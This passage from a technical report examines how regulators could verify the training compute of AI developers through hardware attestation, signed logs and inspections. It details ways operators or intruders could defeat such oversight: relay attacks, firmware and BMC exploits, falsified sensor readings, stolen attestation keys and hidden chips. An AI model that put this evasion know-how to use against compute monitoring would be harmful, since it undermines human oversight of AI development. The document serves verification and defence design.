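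Gu and colleagues could not confirm the whole process because much of the firmware is closed. NVIDIA's talks and patents give conflicting accounts of which processor on the GPU performs the attestation. The team scanned the GPU's control registers, which are small memory locations for settings and status, and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them. But 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values, and NVIDIA has not published what they do. The team also found that the GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave some information about the command queue exposed. An attacker who controlled the server could change that information to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The findings, which the team reported to NVIDIA, raise doubts about the system as a whole but do not include a forged attestation report.

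Confidential computing is also designed for a setting in which the customer's virtual machine is trusted and the company running the server is not. In compute verification, the customer may be the developer whose claim is being checked, and a developer with its own data centre controls both the virtual machine and the server. A verifier can therefore use the GPU's signature but cannot assume that the other protections work against the developer.

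In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported passing the attestation check with a modified driver. The reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. NVML and DCGM get their readings through the driver, so a modified driver could put false utilisation figures in the log even if the GPU is genuine and its firmware is approved. Detecting a modified driver would require attestation of the server's main processor and the software running on it.

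Confidential mode slows training as well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not test the system's security. With that slowdown, a 60-day run would take roughly a week longer. The mode also disables detailed tracing of the GPU's work, to prevent leaks. A verifier who wanted both attestation and tensor-core readings would have to check that DCGM can still provide the readings.

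### Open designs for the root of trust

One answer to closed designs is to publish the root of trust's circuit design and firmware, as Caliptra does. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the project in 2022. The CHIPS Alliance, which hosts it, describes Caliptra as a block that chip designers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. The full version has about 1.6 million logic gates, so it takes up only a small part of a modern AI chip.

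OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust, which the non-profit company lowRISC develops with Google and other partners. It began as a design for a separate security chip, which suits a server board with components from several manufacturers. Caliptra instead sits inside the chip it measures, so there are no exposed wires between the two for an attacker to tamper with.

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for faults. CHIPS Alliance (2025) reports that Caliptra's circuits and firmware have been through an Open Compute Project audit programme. But a verifier cannot easily tell whether a finished chip matches the published design. Caliptra also depends on the rest of the chip. During startup, the chip's own root of trust sends measurements to Caliptra, which stores and later signs them. If closed firmware elsewhere on the chip sends a wrong hash, Caliptra will sign it.

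### Attesting a whole rack

NVIDIA announced its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack in January 2026. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that partners would offer it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA says its confidential computing now covers the full rack, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This would help a verifier treat the rack as one system instead of checking dozens of parts separately.

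A verifier can confirm that every part is genuine and still not know whether the parts are in the same rack. Suppose an operator runs altered firmware on one tray's BMC and keeps an unaltered spare BMC in another room. When first registering the tray, the operator gives the verifier the spare's identity. Each time the verifier sends a nonce, the altered BMC forwards it to the spare, which returns a valid response. The altered BMC keeps producing false power readings.

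An inspector could catch this by checking the identity of the hardware in the tray. A remote check would need evidence that ties the components to each other. In a conference talk about Vera Rubin, Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, said that one challenge is binding separate components together to prevent "relay and substitution attacks". They also mentioned inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. Customers find attestation difficult to check too. In an industry survey cited by VentureBeat, 84 per cent of respondents reported challenges with validating it.

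### Which key should sign the log?

The best evidence would be a reading signed by the device that took it. Current equipment doesn't seem to offer this as a standard feature. NVIDIA lists eight SPDM commands for its network devices, which cover identity, capabilities and measurements, but none signs a power reading or a log entry.

A verifier could get part of the way by using the nonce. Instead of sending a plain random number, it could send:

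nonce = SHA-256(random number, latest log checkpoint)

The result is 32 bytes long, the size that BlueField accepts for a nonce. The signed response would show that the checkpoint existed before the device signed it, and which firmware the device reported then. It would not show that the device produced the readings in the log, because the device does not interpret the nonce and would also sign a checkpoint of invented readings. This is an inference from how the protocol works, and nobody appears to have tested it for compute records.

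A stronger design would give the logging firmware its own key, derived from the device secret and the hash of that firmware. Caliptra has a suitable function, which the CHIPS Alliance says can derive and use keys on behalf of other parts of a chip, for example to sign SPDM responses. Someone would still have to write the logging firmware and arrange for it to receive readings directly from the sensors.

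A firmware-dependent key also covers the time between challenges. Suppose the verifier challenges a controller at 14:00 and 15:00, and the operator loads altered firmware at 14:10 and restores the original at 14:50. Both challenges succeed, but the altered firmware cannot derive the original's key, so the entries from those 40 minutes lack valid signatures. The Open Compute Project calls relying on such a key implicit attestation. Implicit attestation would also save work, since challenging all 9,216 GPUs every hour for 60 days would take about 13.3 million exchanges. It fails if the operator can extract the key from the hardware.

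A rack manager's signature is weaker evidence than each device's own signature, because it shows only that the data passed through the rack manager, not where the data came from. Anyone who controls the rack manager can forge readings for all 72 GPUs with one key, whereas they would need 72 keys if every GPU signed its own readings. The rack manager's signature is still useful as a second layer, because the rack manager can record which devices did and did not report in a given minute.

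### Firmware updates and replaced parts

A firmware update changes a firmware-dependent key, so the log needs a clean handover:

1. Before the update, the logger records the planned change and signs a checkpoint with the old key.
2. The operator saves the old certificate chain. BlueField-3 generates some of its certificates each time it starts and keeps them in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, according to NVIDIA. Without a saved copy, nobody could check the old signatures later.
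3. After the restart, the device answers a fresh challenge, and the verifier compares the new measurements with the new manifest.
4. The new log starts with the final value of the old one and uses the new key.

The certificates for both keys should lead to the same hardware identity. If they don't, the operator has replaced the device rather than updated it.

Large sites will often be partway through an update. NVIDIA expects the two switch chips in a tray to run the same firmware except for brief periods when only one has been updated. A verifier should allow for these brief mismatches, but one that lasts for days needs an explanation.

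When a technician replaces a GPU, the old GPU should sign a final checkpoint first. A broken GPU may be unable to, in which case the verifier would have to treat its last few minutes like any other gap in the log. Replacing a BMC is more serious because the BMC may hold the log. The last checkpoint that reached a witness shows where the old log ended, and the new BMC's log should continue from there.

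### Who the verifier has to trust

Attestation lets a verifier rely less on the operator, but it has to rely on other organisations instead.

| Party | What it has to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Build a root of trust that protects the secret and measures the right code | A design fault lets altered firmware report the approved hash |
| Factory | Give each chip a unique secret and keep no copy | Someone with a copy signs as that chip |
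| Certificate authority | Certify only genuine chips and revoke compromised ones | A fake chip receives a valid certificate |
| Publisher of the manifest | List only firmware that it has checked | The manifest approves firmware that misreports power |

One company may fill several of these roles. NVIDIA says that it endorses its network products and supplies their reference measurements. It also runs the certificate and manifest services for its GPUs. This arrangement is probably acceptable to a US regulator checking an AI developer, although large developers are also NVIDIA's customers. A government that suspects NVIDIA of working with US intelligence might reject the whole chain. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, so without an outside authority they would be certifying evidence about themselves.

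A treaty body could add its own certificate to each chip. The Open Compute Project describes how a data-centre operator can do this with Caliptra. When a chip arrives, the operator adds a random value to its fuses, and the chip derives an identity key from both that value and the factory's secret. Someone who stole only the factory's secret could not reproduce the new key. An inspector could follow the same procedure, as long as the operator did not choose or see the random value.

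Existing interfaces may not support signing with customers' certificates. BlueField-3 has extra slots for these certificates, but the Redfish interface that NVIDIA documents for BlueField can request signatures only with NVIDIA's certificates, in slot 0.

If the operator has written or modified the firmware, the manufacturer's manifest will not contain its hash. The verifier would need to review the source code, build the firmware from it and hash the result. This is more practical for open-source firmware such as OpenBMC, which already has an interface for requesting signed SPDM measurements.

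### Approved firmware can still report false readings

A matching hash shows that the device reported the firmware listed in the manifest, but that firmware may still have faults. Researchers have found serious ones in management controllers. The verifier should also check whether the device is in "invasive debug mode", which can expose or change its keys and firmware. DMTF warns against trusting any device in that mode.

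The firmware measurement does not cover sensors. A power sensor typically works by measuring the small voltage across a resistor of known resistance. If someone fits a resistor with four-fifths of the expected resistance, the firmware will calculate 544 watts for a GPU that is drawing 680. The firmware's hash will still match the manifest, and the device will put a valid signature on the false reading.

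## What can the records still show if the firmware is compromised?

An intruder who takes over a management controller can change a power reading before the device signs it. A firmware bug can have the same effect. In either case, the operator may be honest and know nothing about it.

Some intruders would have a reason to falsify compute records on machines they don't own. A developer who rents servers could break into the servers' controllers to hide a training run from the cloud company and the regulator. A rival government might add false activity to make an honest operator appear to be cheating. Someone using the chips without permission would want to keep their jobs out of the log.

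### What each layer could falsify

The damage depends on which layer the intruder controls and which device signed the records passing through it. The table assumes a fairly strong design, in which each device signs its own readings and outside witnesses hold hourly checkpoints of the log. Its entries are inferences from how the parts work, because nobody has built the whole system.

| Compromised layer | Could falsify | Could only withhold | Stays sound |
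|---|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | That GPU's activity, power and energy readings | Nothing from other devices | Readings from other GPUs, the tray's own sensors and the power shelves; job records |
| Management controller | Readings from the tray's own sensors, the event log and the list of components | Signed readings and attestation responses from the tray's GPUs | GPU-signed readings that arrive; power-shelf readings; job records |
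| Rack manager | Rack totals, and the record of which devices reported | Signed records from trays and power shelves | Every signed record that arrives |
| Host software, including the scheduler | Job records; DCGM and NVML readings | GPU attestation reports that the verifier requests through the driver | Signed readings that leave the server out-of-band |
| Log server | Its own summaries, and unsigned entries since the last checkpoint | Any new entry | Device-signed entries, and all entries under a checkpoint that a witness holds |

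An intruder gains little by withholding records if the verifier assumes that chips ran at peak speed during every gap. Job records are the most vulnerable, because no other layer records which chips were assigned to which job.

Current equipment mostly lacks these signatures, so a compromised management controller could rewrite the GPUs' readings as easily as withhold them.

Signatures may also fail to reveal an intruder's code because a device typically measures its firmware as it starts. An intruder who exploits a fault in the running program leaves the stored firmware unchanged, so the device keeps its approved hash and may sign whatever the intruder's code supplies. Restarting the device removes code that exists only in memory. Code that survives a restart must be in storage, where the next measurement should reveal it, provided the measurement covers that part of the firmware.

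### Faults in real management controllers

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team attacked a management-controller firmware package that many server makers use. Without the source code, the team found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability.

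Some of the failures were basic. The firmware encrypted users' passwords but stored the keys beside them, and it lacked standard protections against memory errors. The team obtained every user's password and found a way to run its own code on the controller without logging in. From the controller, it reached the server's operating system and turned off secure boot. AMI, which makes the firmware, issued patches. The fault that let the team in without a password was in code for logging telemetry, so a more elaborate logging system could add weaknesses. NVIDIA does not report changing a power reading, but a team with that much control presumably could have.

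Attackers have used a different flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, it let an attacker bypass the login check remotely through Redfish, the interface that a compute log would probably rely on. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and sells firmware security products, so it has an interest in the publicity, but CISA decided to list it. The flaw affects version 12 of the firmware before 12.7 and version 13 before 13.5. CISA set a deadline of 16 July 2025 to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product.

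Controllers in servers from Supermicro, a large server maker, check the signature on new firmware before installing it, but they took the list of parts to check from the uploaded file itself. An intruder with administrator access could therefore install altered firmware that passed the check and remained after a restart. Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed how to get around the fix and described a similar flaw on a board that Supermicro advertised as having a root of trust. That root of trust checked the program that starts the controller but not the core of the controller's operating system, so the altered software still ran, and a log signed on that board would have depended on unchecked code.

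Supermicro's second round of fixes also failed. The third, in January 2026, seems to have worked, according to *Have you patched?* by Ivanov (2026) of the firmware security company Binarly. But Ivanov notes that Supermicro did not replace its signing keys, and that on one board it put the new checks in a less protected part of the software, where an intruder with full control of the controller could perhaps skip them.

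A flaw disclosed in 2026 let attackers change users' passwords on Cisco's management controllers and take full control of the hardware. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reports that installing the update was the only remedy. In August 2026 the researcher HD Moore presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities in management controllers from eight vendors, most of them unpatched at the time. Network World's *Out of band, out of mind* reports that these flaws raised the share of controllers on internal networks that an intruder could get into without cracking a password from 12 per cent to about a third. The sample came from customers of Moore's company, runZero, and a carefully run AI data centre may do better.

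### How an intruder moves between layers

The table covers each layer separately, but an intruder in one may be able to reach the next. A notice from the UAE Cyber Security Council describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPU servers that let an administrator on the server's BMC become an administrator on the GPU board's separate controller. NVIDIA fixed it in firmware version 1.6.0. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists a later flaw with the same effect in early firmware for the GB200, GB300 and B300. A verifier who compared readings from the two controllers, believing them to be independent, could have received the same false reading from both.

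Intruders can also reach the BMC from a rented server. Many servers have an internal channel through which the operating system can send commands to the BMC without a separate password. Network World warns that this gives anyone with full control of the operating system a direct path to the BMC. Out-of-band readings protect against a dishonest tenant only if the operator has closed that channel. Operators should also reinstall the BMC's firmware between tenants. In Eclypsium's podcast *BTS #52* (2025), staff recall that the company's researchers found a cloud provider in 2019 that did not do this, so one customer's altered firmware could have stayed on the server for the next customer.

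An attacker could also compromise the firmware that starts the server's main processor. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports a critical flaw in EDK II, the shared code from which many manufacturers build this firmware. Researchers from Anthropic and Google found the flaw and planned to keep it private until January 2027, but a public code change revealed it. A patch exists, and nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. However, each manufacturer still has to produce its own update, which could take months. Until a server is updated, it could pass attestation while running firmware with a publicly known flaw.

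### One rack manager or thousands of controllers

The 128-rack cluster in the earlier example has at least 3,456 management controllers. Reviewing the rack managers' firmware would be much less work than reviewing every controller's, especially since the controllers do not all run the same version. In *The $7 Trillion Control Problem*, Philhower (2026) cites one developer's count of roughly 60 OpenBMC builds in a single high-end AI rack, with security fixes reaching them at different speeds.

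But a rack manager that can send commands to every tray also gives an intruder access to every tray. The effect on a compute estimate depends on how many GPUs one break-in covers. At the peak speed used earlier, this is the most that those GPUs could do over 60 days:

| What the intruder controls | GPUs affected | Maximum FLOP in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| One tray's management controller | 4 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
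| One rack manager | 72 | 9.3 × 10^23 |
| Software that manages all the racks | 9,216 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

Losing trustworthy records from a tray or even a rack would rarely matter for a threshold of 10^26 operations, because the verifier could assume the worst about that hardware and still reach a conclusion. If the central software were compromised, however, the records for the whole run could be unreliable.

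Attackers do target such software. HPE's OneView, which manages a data centre's hardware from one interface, had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code on it without logging in. WASOC's *HPE OneView Critical Vulnerability* (2026), a notice from the Western Australian government's security centre, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. CISA has confirmed that attackers are using it, according to Help Net Security's *Recently fixed HPE OneView flaw is being exploited (CVE-2025-37164)* (2026). Ironic, an open-source program that prepares servers for new users, had a narrower flaw that let someone with permission to deploy a server send raw commands to the server's BMC, according to OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026).

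The readings can be recorded centrally without giving the device that collects them a password that can change firmware or power limits. Even a read-only account carries some risk. IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868* describes a flaw in OpenBMC that let read-only users make themselves administrators. A verifier with a read-only account on an affected machine, or a hacker who had stolen the verifier's password, could have taken control of it. It would be safer for each tray to send its readings out, so that neither the collector nor the verifier needs an account on the BMC.

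Shared code also centralises risk. Philhower, a marketing manager at AMI, argues for a single OpenBMC code base, which AMI would like to supply. Reviewers would have less to read, and fixes could reach every product sooner. But a mistake in shared code also reaches every product, as happened with one of Moore's findings in OpenBMC. A verifier who wants to check one reading against another should prefer devices with unrelated firmware. Even power shelves and BMCs may share code, since runZero lists power equipment from Raritan alongside the server controllers among the affected products.

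### Performance counters as evidence

Ansari compares three ways to count operations on a chip. Designers could spread thousands of small security circuits across it, place a separate "guarantee processor" in tamper-proof housing beside it, or reuse the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

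Compromised GPU firmware could mislead a verifier that relies on the operation counters alone. It could report half of the true number of operations, and no other device counts them. Power readings also pass through firmware, but several devices measure the same electricity, so the verifier can compare their readings.

The argument is less convincing as a reason to leave the counters out of the log. The H100 counts instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips as well as operations, so an intruder who halved only one count would leave a mismatch. An intruder with full control of the GPU's firmware could adjust all the counts, but would have to do so on thousands of GPUs to matter. Known faults give an intruder far less control. The notice about Hopper servers also covers a GPU firmware flaw that let a tenant write to a register it should not have been able to change, but the only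 listed consequence is a crash or loss of service.

A guarantee processor would also run its own firmware, and Ansari calls it a single point of failure. Nobody has yet built one for this purpose, whereas the counters are already in use. Ansari suggests using the counters in the near term for domestic rules, where operators cooperate, and enclosed processors for treaties. If the operator is honest, the counters are probably good enough to refine an estimate of training compute, but the upper limit should still come from chip-hours and peak speed.

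### Which defences would have helped

**Separate roots of trust** limit how far an intruder can get with one set of stolen credentials. An intruder who moved from the BMC to the GPU board's controller would still lack the keys inside the GPUs. Supermicro's board shows that what each root covers matters more than how many there are. Many controllers also offer nothing to check, though NVIDIA documents attestation for the BMCs in some of its equipment. In the podcast, Eclypsium's Wes Dobry overstated the problem when he said that no management controller could attest to its firmware or came with a reference manifest. The other problem he raised may be harder to fix. Software can install firmware on a modern controller but usually cannot read it back, so an inspector cannot compare what is running with what the operator installed.

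**Signing at the device** would have protected GPU readings from most of the controller flaws described above. It works best when a small, separate circuit holds the key and receives readings directly from the sensors. If the BMC's main software can get any text signed, an intruder who controls that software can get false readings signed.

**One-way export** sends log entries through a link that physically cannot carry data back, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An intruder on the log server could not use the link to reach the racks. Because the receiver cannot request a lost entry again, each entry needs a number so that gaps are visible. The link also cannot carry the verifier's nonces to the devices, so attestation needs a second, very low-bandwidth channel or a courier. Malformed entries could still compromise the log server, and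 the link would carry false readings as well as true ones.

**Reproducible builds** let anyone compile the published source code and get the same file as the manufacturer, with the same hash. This would expose extra code that the manufacturer, or a hacker on its build servers, had added to the finished firmware. It would not have helped with the faults in this section that were already in the source code. It also requires the source code of every component, and commercial versions of OpenBMC often include proprietary parts.

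**Independent review** has the best record, since outsiders found nearly all of these flaws. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, found a fault that could permanently compromise its supplier's controllers, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*. Publishing the code isn't enough by itself. OpenBMC's code has been public for years, yet in September 2026 *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) announced critical flaws in how it checks logins and permissions. Reviewers also have to test the repairs, since Supermicro's first two were inadequate. A verifier could build review into its reference manifest by setting an expiry date for each firmware version and removing versions with serious known faults.

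### Recovering a compromised controller

Reinstalling the server's operating system, or even replacing its disks, does not remove an intruder from the BMC, as Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* points out. The controller may not be able to repair itself either, because altered firmware could report a successful update without performing one. A sound recovery would probably go like this:

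1. The operator sends the last log checkpoint to a witness and saves a copy of the suspect firmware, if it can extract one.
2. A technician installs clean firmware through a path that the old firmware does not control, such as a separate root of trust or a direct connection to the memory chip.
3. The operator replaces every password and key that the controller could have read.
4. The device answers a fresh attestation challenge, and the verifier compares the result with a manifest that excludes the faulty version.
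5. The operator checks every other device that the controller could reach, starting with the GPU board and anything on the same management network.
6. A new log begins with the final checkpoint of the old one and an entry that explains the break.

The manifest in step 4 matters because a signature check alone would still accept Supermicro's earlier, faulty firmware. However, the company's latest checks block downgrades to those versions in other ways.

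### Records from before the discovery

A vulnerability is not evidence that someone exploited it. If a verifier rejected all records from firmware that later turned out to have a serious fault, it would probably have few records left.

The verifier needs to know when the faulty firmware was installed on each device and when recovery finished. Records from outside that period are as reliable as they were before. An intrusion discovered within it may have begun at any time between installation and discovery, so the verifier should treat the affected readings as doubtful from the day of installation unless other evidence shows when the intrusion began. The log's entries for firmware updates can establish the installation date if a witness held a checkpoint covering them at the time.

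An intruder who copies a signing key in May can sign a false reading and date it March, so the verifier should rely on checkpoints that witnesses held before the theft. Entries written between the last checkpoint and the break-in would need to have been signed with forward-secure keys.

When some readings are unreliable, the verifier can still calculate an upper limit on the computation by assuming that the GPUs ran at peak speed during that period. Suppose the records show 40 per cent utilisation throughout the 60-day run on 9,216 GPUs, but researchers later find a fault in firmware that all the GPUs received on day 20. The verifier accepts the readings for the first 20 days, which give 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and assumes peak speed for the other 40, which adds 8.0 × 10^25. The total of 9.6 × 10^25 is still below a threshold of 10^26. If the GPUs had received the faulty firmware on day 10,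 the total would be 1.07 × 10^26, and the verifier could not rule out a violation without other evidence, such as readings from the power shelves.

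## What can the records still show if the operator is dishonest?

An operator can do everything an intruder can. It also holds the administrator passwords, controls the building and decides which machines join the log. It can prepare a deception before the first log entry, so the verifier may never receive honest records to compare with the false ones.

O'Gara and colleagues have doubts about relying on management software for regulation, but they think it may be the easiest option for a friendly actor. They were discussing rules on cluster size, but two of the tools they name, DCGM and UFM, would also supply readings for a compute log. An operator normally wants these readings to be accurate because it uses them to find faults, but it may have a reason to falsify them once a regulator uses them to enforce a limit.

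### Four kinds of deception

A dishonest operator could deceive the verifier in four ways even if nobody could alter or delete a log entry and every enrolled chip reported on time. Enrolment means registering a chip's identity with the verifier before the chip starts work.

| Deception | Would the perfect log reveal it? | What else the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips never enrolled | No, because they make no entries | Manufacturers' and shippers' records, and inspections |
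| False job labels | Only if a label conflicts with the chips' readings | A way to test what the job did, such as re-running part of it |
| False readings at the source | Only if some readings conflict with others | Meters that the operator does not control, and inspection of the sensors |
| Keys taken from the hardware | Only if the real device and the forger both make entries for the same period | Limits on physical access, and evidence of any tampering |

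In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. A rational cheat will choose the deception most likely to succeed. If an operator has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a second cluster secret, a log that catches 99 per cent of false labels will mostly encourage it to build the second cluster.

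An operator could also combine smaller deceptions. It could exceed a threshold of 10^26 operations by performing 6 × 10^25 on unenrolled chips and another 6 × 10^25 under false labels, with neither amount above the threshold on its own. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by designing each check to detect violations half as large as the one that matters.

### False labels and false readings

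A perfect log stops an operator from renaming a training run after the regulator asks about it, but not from submitting the run under a false label. The readings will expose some false labels. For example, if a rack is labeled idle but its GPUs are drawing 600 watts each, the operator has to explain why. Training disguised as inference was harder to spot in the classifier tests described earlier.

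An altered sensor or a modified driver can produce false readings. These can lower an estimate of total compute based on utilisation, but they cannot lower a ceiling based on chip-hours and peak speed.

Suppose the 9,216-GPU cluster trains a model in 8-bit arithmetic for 60 days at 45 per cent utilisation, for a total of 1.07 × 10^26 operations. A modified driver reduces every utilisation reading by a fifth. The log then shows 36 per cent utilisation and a total of 8.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold, and the readings are all consistent with each other. The ceiling of 2.4 × 10^26 is still correct but too high to show whether the run broke the rule.

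Power readings are harder to falsify than software counters because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, doing so generally requires physically changing the equipment. An operator's technicians could make those changes, but they would have to alter thousands of boards as well as the power shelves, or the totals would not match.

### Keys taken from the hardware

Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the rest of the machine, including its administrator. The processor can sign a report about what is running there. A verifier who does not trust the machine could have the logging software run in this area, but in 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on these environments.

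- **WireTap** used equipment costing less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek, and broke the attestation system for one of Intel's protected environments.
- **Battering RAM** used equipment costing less than $50, according to Keysight (2025). Intel acknowledges that both this attack and WireTap can reach attestation keys.
- **TEE.fail** worked on newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors, in some cases from fully updated machines. They also showed that an attacker could use the stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI jobs without its protections.

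All three require physical access to the server. That requirement gives some protection to a cloud customer, whose main worry is a stranger getting into the data centre, but it doesn't protect a verifier, because the operator can open its own servers whenever it likes.

The manufacturers do not claim to protect against such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that a robust fix needs new hardware and that waiting for one is unrealistic for now. As a stopgap, Sakurai proposes that the organisation managing a machine issue a certificate for its processor's unique identifier, so that customers can reject reports from machines outside that organisation's guarded buildings.

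This stopgap relies on the organisation to protect its own machines from attack, which a verifier cannot count on a dishonest operator to do. But Sakurai's design lets any organisation issue the certificates, so an inspectorate might be able to adapt it. Inspectors could certify a server after examining and sealing it, then revoke the certificate if they later found the seal broken, though this would work only if the seal reliably showed tampering.

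An operator with a stolen key can write false entries whose signatures and inclusion proofs are all valid. In the worst case, the operator also moves the GPU to a secret site and leaves behind an ordinary computer that signs "idle" entries with the GPU's key. The purchase records and the log would both look complete, and only a visit would reveal the empty slot. The published attacks took keys from Intel and AMD processors, not from GPUs, so this deception would need a further attack.

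Since each enrolled GPU would have its own key, a stolen key would compromise only one GPU. The attacking equipment is reusable, though, so the main obstacles to stealing more keys would be the labour involved and the risk that somebody reveals the theft.

### Chips that never joined the log

Unenrolled chips are the hardest problem for a log because they leave no entries to check. The verifier has to start from records that other organisations made for their own reasons, and work towards the log:

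1. The manufacturer lists the identity of every chip it made and the first buyer.
2. Shipping and customs records show where each chip went.
3. An installation record places the chip in a particular rack, where it answers an attestation challenge.
4. The chip's first log entry follows soon afterwards.
5. A repair, resale or disposal record closes its time at the site.

A chip that reaches the second step but has no log entry a month later needs an explanation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a treaty version of this check, which tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building.

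For the 9,216-GPU cluster, the comparison might come out like this, with invented figures:

| Record | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Shipped to the operator by the manufacturer | 10,000 |
| Enrolled in the log | 9,216 |
| Spares in sealed storage | 240 |
| Returned to the manufacturer | 120 |
| Resold, with the buyer's confirmation | 144 |
| No explanation | 280 |

At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 280 of these GPUs could perform 3.6 × 10^24 operations in 60 days, which is small compared with 10^26. Unlike a gap in the log, however, a missing chip can keep running until somebody finds it. Over a full year, the same 280 GPUs could perform up to 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold. The verifier should therefore keep counting missing chips from one quarter to the next.

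The first step is made easier by how few companies produce AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, while only three firms make their high-bandwidth memory. A verifier could therefore count chips at a handful of factories. Counting there would also help with companies such as Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips and so have no outside seller to report the purchase.

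Chips can escape the records more easily at later steps. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence of large-scale smuggling of AI chips to countries under export controls. They also mention reports from 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. A registry limited to data-centre chips would miss those cards. A new registry would also miss chips sold before it began, unless their owners reported them.

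### What public sources can find

Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Using public sources, Epoch located facilities that hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15 per cent. It traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them.

Epoch's search covered only large facilities that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so the other 85 per cent are not necessarily hidden. A regulator with legal powers could ask owners to list their sites and would probably account for most of the rest quickly.

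The ownership figure is more reassuring, but it does not show where the chips are. At least 12.7 million chips had a known owner but were not in any facility that Epoch had located. A large cloud company could also enrol most of its chips and deliberately keep a hall of them out of the log, and Epoch's ownership figures would be the same.

That leaves about 4.5 million chips that Epoch did not trace to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is too high to rule out a hidden cluster capable of 10^26 operations in a quarter, which would need only about 32,000 chips at 40 per cent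 utilisation, assuming the round figure of 10^15 operations a second per chip used at the start. However, a million untraced chips are not evidence that anyone has gathered 32,000 of them in one place.

Satellites can help find large undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten judge them reliable above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, because a site of that size needs conspicuous cooling equipment. One classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These judgements assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is hiding it, Koopmanschap and Barten say that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

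A patient developer might not need to hide a site that large. About 8,000 of the round-number chips could reach 10^26 operations in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, and a site of that size is just below what satellites reliably detect. Satellites also cannot detect unenrolled racks inside a known data centre. Finding those requires a count inside the building or electricity measurements.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

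Remote records cannot confirm that a rack exists, that the GPU in a slot has the right identity, or that nobody has attached something to the board, but an inspector can check all three. Inspectors do not have to open every server, because a large violation needs many chips.

The 9,216-GPU cluster has 2,304 compute trays. If the operator has tampered with 300 of them and an inspector opens 50 at random, the chance that all 50 are untouched is less than one in 1,000. If the operator has tampered with only ten, the inspector will miss them all about 80 per cent of the time. However, even in 8-bit arithmetic at peak speed, the 40 GPUs in those ten trays could perform only about 10^24 operations in 60 days, or 1 per cent of a threshold of 10^26. These figures hold only if the inspector chooses the trays without warning and recognises any tampering in them.

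Sampling works less well against deceptions that need only a few altered devices. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised machines could connect two supposedly separate clusters. This matters most for rules that limit cluster size.

Seals can show whether anyone has tampered with hardware since it was inspected. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of a data centre's chips. Most data centres already have cameras, but the verifier would need its own, or at least control of the footage, because a dishonest operator could edit the recordings as easily as its logs.

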